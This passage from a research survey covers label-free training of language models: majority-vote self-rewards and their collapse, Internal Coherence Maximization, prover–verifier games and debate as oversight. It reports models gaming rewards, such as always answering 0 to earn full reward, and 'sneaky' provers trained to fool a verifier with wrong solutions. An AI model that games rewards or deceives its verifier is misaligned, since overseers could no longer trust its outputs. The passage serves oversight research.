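- They stopped training at the peak, which they could identify by checking accuracy on 1% of the problems for which they had true answers.
- They computed the majority answers once, from the original model, and trained against these stored labels. Training was much more stable and accuracy was comparable.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, chosen either by the true success rate or by how often the original model agreed with itself. This prevented the collapse for at least three passes through the data.

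Stored labels worked, even though the student in GAD exploited the discriminator when it was frozen. This is probably because a stored label accepts only one answer to one problem, so giving the same answer to every problem earns almost nothing. GAD's frozen discriminator could give a high score to a new kind of bad answer, such as a very long one. The stored labels can still be wrong, in which case the model learns the original model's mistakes.

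### Why the votes go wrong

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues tested whether better tuning could prevent the collapse. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on five rewards computed from its own output. One was the majority vote, and the other four measured the model's confidence. They varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of solutions per problem and the penalty for drift. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse, and the most stable one failed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

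The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, which favours short text, so the model's answers became too brief. Rewards based on low entropy led the model to repeat itself, because repeated words are easy to predict. Majority voting declined more slowly than these rewards.

He and colleagues also analysed the majority vote mathematically. Suppose a share p of the model's probability is on the majority answer. If the program kept the reward fixed and trained the model fully, with a penalty of weight β for drifting from the current policy, the new share would be

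p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a share of 0.40 becomes 0.64, and repeating the calculation gives 0.83 and 0.93. Real training moves only part of the way at each step, but in the same direction. If the majority answer never changes, the model ends up giving it every time, whether or not it is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly shows that a majority-vote reward pushes a model towards the answer it is already most likely to give.

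This theorem explains only part of the collapse. A model that always gave its original majority answers would be about as accurate as the original model with majority voting, which is usually better than a single attempt. Accuracy should therefore rise and level off. It can fall later only if the majority answers themselves change, and the theorem assumes they don't. They can change when the model learns a habit on some problems, such as the fixed final answer that Shafayat and colleagues describe, and carries it over to others, where it determines the majority answer too.

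A separate experiment supports the view that these rewards mostly strengthen existing preferences. He and colleagues trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time, with one of the confidence rewards. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident without changing whether its preferred answer was right. The effects on other problems were less predictable. Training on any one of six problems that the model usually got wrong corrected its answers to two other problems, presumably because it was already close to answering those correctly.

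*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that works out an answer and then fails to give it. After 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams of sucrose must be added to 100 grams of water to reach a certain concentration, then gave its final answer as 0. It also derived the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Every attempt gave the same final answer, so every attempt received the full reward, even though that answer did not reflect what the model could work out.

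*Two is better than one* (2026) combines answer agreement with model confidence to make the internal reward harder to exploit, and adds regularisation to reduce collapse. This may delay the failure, but both signals come from the same model, so a confident and consistent error can satisfy both. He and colleagues consider external checks more promising, such as running a program or checking a formal proof. A proof checker's standard stays the same when the model changes. Their early experiment with rewards based on checking solutions showed sustained improvement, though such checks are available only for some kinds of question.

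Researchers still disagree about majority-vote rewards. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) sets out to explain why these rewards can track verified rewards and when they could replace verification. It describes the conditions for success as unsettled and lists earlier findings that some apparent gains came from contaminated test data or from rewards unrelated to correctness. The early success is therefore real in some experiments, but a rise in accuracy doesn't establish that agreement caused it.

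### Internal Coherence Maximization

A more elaborate approach looks for agreement across many questions. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a whole dataset without human help. ICM assumes that a pretrained model already has concepts such as mathematical correctness, so a good set of labels should fit together as examples of one concept the model has.

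The main part of the score is mutual predictability. The program shows the model all the labelled examples except one, measures the probability the model gives to the remaining label, and repeats this for every example. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities:

P = Σ log q(label i | example i and all the other labelled examples)

P alone can be maximised trivially by giving every example the same label. Suppose the right labels are a mixture of "true" and "false", and the model predicts each with a probability of 0.9. Each contributes log 0.9, or −0.105. If every label is "true", the pattern is easy to learn, and the model might predict each label with a probability of 0.99. Each then contributes only −0.010, so these useless labels score higher than the right ones.

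ICM therefore adds a check for logical consistency. Two different answers to a mathematics problem can't both be true, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B can't be better than A. The complete score is

U = α · P − I

where I counts contradictions and α sets the balance between the two parts.

Finding the best labels directly would take too long, so the program searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions this creates. The program keeps the change if the score improves, and otherwise accepts it with a probability that falls as the search continues. It can also return to earlier examples, which lets it correct a bad start. The repair step was necessary because subtracting I from the score still left many contradictions.

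The amount of protection that the check provides depends on the task. When Wen and colleagues removed it, ICM rarely fell back on identical labels for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On Alpaca, where the model compares two replies for helpfulness and harmlessness, it almost always did. With the check in place, they trained models on the labels and obtained these accuracies:

| Task | Trained on human-supplied or benchmark labels | Trained on ICM labels |
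|---|---|---|
| Judging school mathematics solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Comparing replies in Alpaca | 65.5 | 68.0 |

The first two rows compare ICM with the benchmarks' own correct labels, which makes the small gaps impressive. The Alpaca result is harder to interpret because the human training labels came from one person per example, while the test labels came from a vote among four people. ICM may have avoided some individual annotators' noise, but the test still measured agreement with people.

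Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with a reward model based on human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and programming. The scores came from another reward model, which Anthropic used in training Claude 4 Opus, so this test also relied on an existing judge.

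Logical consistency removes some degenerate answers, but it can't by itself identify the true ones. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the model has to decide whether honesty is more harmless than lying and whether writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. Reversing every label would produce no contradiction. The model selects the correct labels because of what it learned during pretraining. The Honolulu and Nairobi example has the same problem and the same solution, which is to rely on the original model for information about which answers are true.

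*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) relates mutual predictability to the joint probability of all the labels, which can be calculated by predicting each label from those before it, as a language model does with the words of a sentence. Under suitable conditions the two measures approximately agree, so ICM is in effect a search for the set of labels to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability, subject to the logical check. Whether those labels are true depends on the model and the question.

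Wen and colleagues demonstrated the limit with an artificial preference for poems that mention the sun. Nothing in the task indicated this preference, and ICM did no better than chance. This kind of failure is easy to detect with labels. The model may also find a clear, consistent concept that is the wrong one, which is harder to notice.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Their methods included one similar to ICM that takes less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. On statements from a political fact-checking website, most methods sorted statements by political leaning even when prompted for factual correctness. On mathematics problems, they performed worse when the prompt included a note that someone agreed with one of the solutions,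 although that person was right only half the time.

They also tested training sets with very few examples of one kind, such as one malicious sequence of computer commands among a hundred. A third test mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no objectively correct label, to see whether the methods would be less confident about the opinions. No method reliably did well on any of the three challenges. Combining several methods, or adding labels from easier tasks, helped only partly. Earlier benchmarks may therefore have made label-free methods look safer than they are, because truth was the most obvious pattern in their data.

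### Helpful and deceptive provers

A prover–verifier game combines cooperative and adversarial training. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large language model, the prover, to write solutions to school mathematics problems. A much smaller model, the verifier, judged whether the solutions were correct. They prompted the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". The helpful prover had to convince the verifier with correct solutions, and the sneaky prover with incorrect ones.

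Like the consensus game, this game assigns a role at random. The crucial difference is what happens when the generator has to produce something false. In the consensus game it earns a reward if the discriminator recognises the answer as false, and in the prover–verifier game it earns one if the verifier accepts it as true. The judge's labels differ as well:

| | GAN | Consensus game | Prover–verifier game |
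|---|---|---|---|
| Judge has to identify | Generated text | The hidden signal | Incorrect solutions |
| Source of the judge's labels | Where the text came from | A coin toss | Known answers |
| Writer's aim | To pass as real | To be understood | To convince, with right or wrong solutions |
| Link to the outside world | Real text | Starting policies | Known answers |

Each round first trains the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, including convincing errors from previous rounds, and then trains the prover by reinforcement learning. A convincing solution earns the prover a positive reward if the solution's correctness matches the prover's assigned role and a negative one if it doesn't. An unconvincing solution always earns −1.

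The verifier became harder to fool over successive rounds. Kirchner and colleagues tested this by training new sneaky provers against it. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's computation remained vulnerable for several rounds. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computation.

Human contractors, given 45 seconds per solution, also judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds of training. A prover trained only to reach the right answer was more accurate than the helpful prover, but its solutions became increasingly hard to follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a checkable form. It reports stable training without the helpful prover's loss of accuracy.

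Kirchner and colleagues also tried a variation that removed the provers' roles and rewarded every prover for convincing the verifier. The verifier still learned from its errors and became somewhat more robust, but people did not judge the solutions more accurately in later rounds. This suggests that adversarial training can strengthen a verifier without making the prover's solutions clearer, although they warn that this human study had design flaws.

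The balance between the two models mattered, as it had for language GANs. Training was unstable when the verifier used only a ten-thousandth of the prover's training computation. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they could not rule out poor settings as the cause. If they are right, having one model both answer and judge calls for caution.

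This evidence does not support oversight without labels, because the game needs known answers to distinguish helpful solutions from deceptive ones. Kirchner and colleagues suggest training on questions with known answers and hoping that the skills carry over to questions without them. They also mention consistency as a possible substitute for labels, but this would bring back the problem of shared errors. A false answer the models agreed on would count as correct, and a prover that exposed it would be penalized.

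### From language GANs to oversight

Language GANs fell behind ordinary language models, while several cooperative systems did better. One might conclude from this history that overseers should reward models for agreeing instead of setting them against each other.

But language GANs failed for reasons that may have little to do with oversight. Their gradients were noisy, and comparisons with weak baselines had exaggerated their early success. Adversarial rewards later improved pretrained models. Language GANs also performed worse than maximum likelihood training, which an overseer without labels can't use. In debate, a proposed method of adversarial oversight, two models argue for different answers before a judge. They can do this without being trained to, so noisy gradients need not be a problem, and their purpose is to inform the judge rather than to imitate real text.

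This objection defeats the general argument for agreement. The case for or against debate has to rest on experiments, and Kirchner and colleagues' review of these describes mixed results. One study found that debate did not help people who had limited time. Another found it more useful to human judges than a single adviser who argued for the right answer only half the time. In a third, language models trained only to be persuasive helped both human and model judges. Most of these experiments used questions about a story, and the arguments were largely quotations from it, so they provide less evidence about problems where the debaters simply reason better than the judge.

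However, some lessons from language GANs do not depend on noisy gradients, including the need for a strong baseline. A language model sampled at a lower temperature had matched or beaten years of adversarial work without retraining. The equivalent baseline for agreement rewards is the majority answer from several attempts by the original model. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on unlabelled test problems and then took a majority vote, they found only limited gains over a vote by the original model. The consensus game also barely improved on majority voting in school mathematics, where the smaller model scored 15.1% with the game and 14.7% with voting. Agreement training evidently works in part by teaching a model to give in one attempt the answer it would have reached by voting.

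Training can also fail because of what the reward leaves out. SeqGAN's reward and the majority vote both favour a single output, however accurately the program estimates the gradient. The majority-vote collapse occurred in a strong pretrained model that had learned successfully at first. Better optimisation doesn't remove such a solution and may help the model find it. This suggests a similar problem with debate. If a judge responds to confidence or fluency, training a debater to win rewards it for exploiting that, and the opponent can correct the judge only if the judge can follow the correction.

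Agreement rewards and debate differ most on questions where a model's usual answer is wrong. An agreement reward then pushes the model further towards the error. A debate gives one side an incentive to argue for the right answer, if the program assigns a debater to that side, but the judge still has to recognise the better argument.
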